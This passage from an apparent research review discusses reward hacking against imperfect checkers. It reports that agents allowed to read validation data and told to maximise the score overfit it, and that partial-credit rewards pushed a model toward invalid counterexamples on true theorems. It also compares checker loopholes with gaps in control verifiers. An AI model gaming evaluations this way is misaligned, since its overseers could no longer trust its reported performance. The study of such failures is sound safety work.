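Access to the held-out data also matters. When Bertran and colleagues let agents read the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on that data than on a separate test set. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes protecting a held-out set either by restricting what the search can learn from it or by freezing the chosen candidates and scoring them once at the end.

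### A checker that training did not fool

Training against an imperfect checker doesn't always lead a model to exploit it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove false mathematical statements. They made each statement by removing one assumption from a true theorem. A Python program for each statement tests whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion.

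One of the researchers then judged 177 of these decisions by hand, with no second judge. Of the 101 accepted answers, 99 were valid, and 74 of the 76 rejections were correct. Zouak and colleagues found no sign of exploitation, but with two errors in 101, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as about 7%. They also report that no error came from a faulty checking program. This is hard to reconcile with one of the two false acceptances, where the answer did not violate the conclusion, because the program is supposed to test for that.

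The task probably explains much of the good result. A counterexample is a single object, and the program checks it against every condition in the definition. The sufficiency checker did not test precision, so it did not penalize padding.

Scores on the held-out statements still did not reveal an important difference between two versions of the model. One version earned partial credit for satisfying the assumptions, and the other earned credit only for violating the conclusion, even if its answer broke an assumption. Both solved about half of the held-out false statements. Of 347 true theorems in a separate test, the partial-credit version recognised 34% as true under the training prompt, and the other recognised 65%. Under partial credit, an invalid counterexample could earn up to 0.35 while declining to give one earned −0.20, so training favoured attempts even where no counterexample existed.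 Every training and held-out statement was supposed to be false, so the checker scored attempts only on statements expected to have a counterexample.

### Where the parallel with control certificates holds and breaks

That check did not cover true theorems, just as many Lyapunov checks do not cover states near the equilibrium. Padding by citing every feature satisfies the sufficiency checker, much as B = −1 satisfies a barrier formula with no initial set. In both cases, adding one condition fixes the check.

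Moya and colleagues' argument also applies here. If a stable and an unstable system differ only inside an excluded ball, a verifier that skips the ball cannot distinguish them, however many verdicts it returns.

The two settings differ in the final check. A sound verifier's pass is still a proof, however many candidates it rejected first. A reward checker scores only the answers it receives, so even a perfect record on held-out prompts gives only a statistical estimate for similar prompts. Missing conditions are also easier to add in control, where testing f(0) = 0 takes one evaluation, than for harmful text, where people have to label more examples.

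A pessimistic control verifier only wastes time and rejects more candidates, but a pessimistic reward checker can leave the final model worse than the starting model, as the 15% noise did in both original runs.
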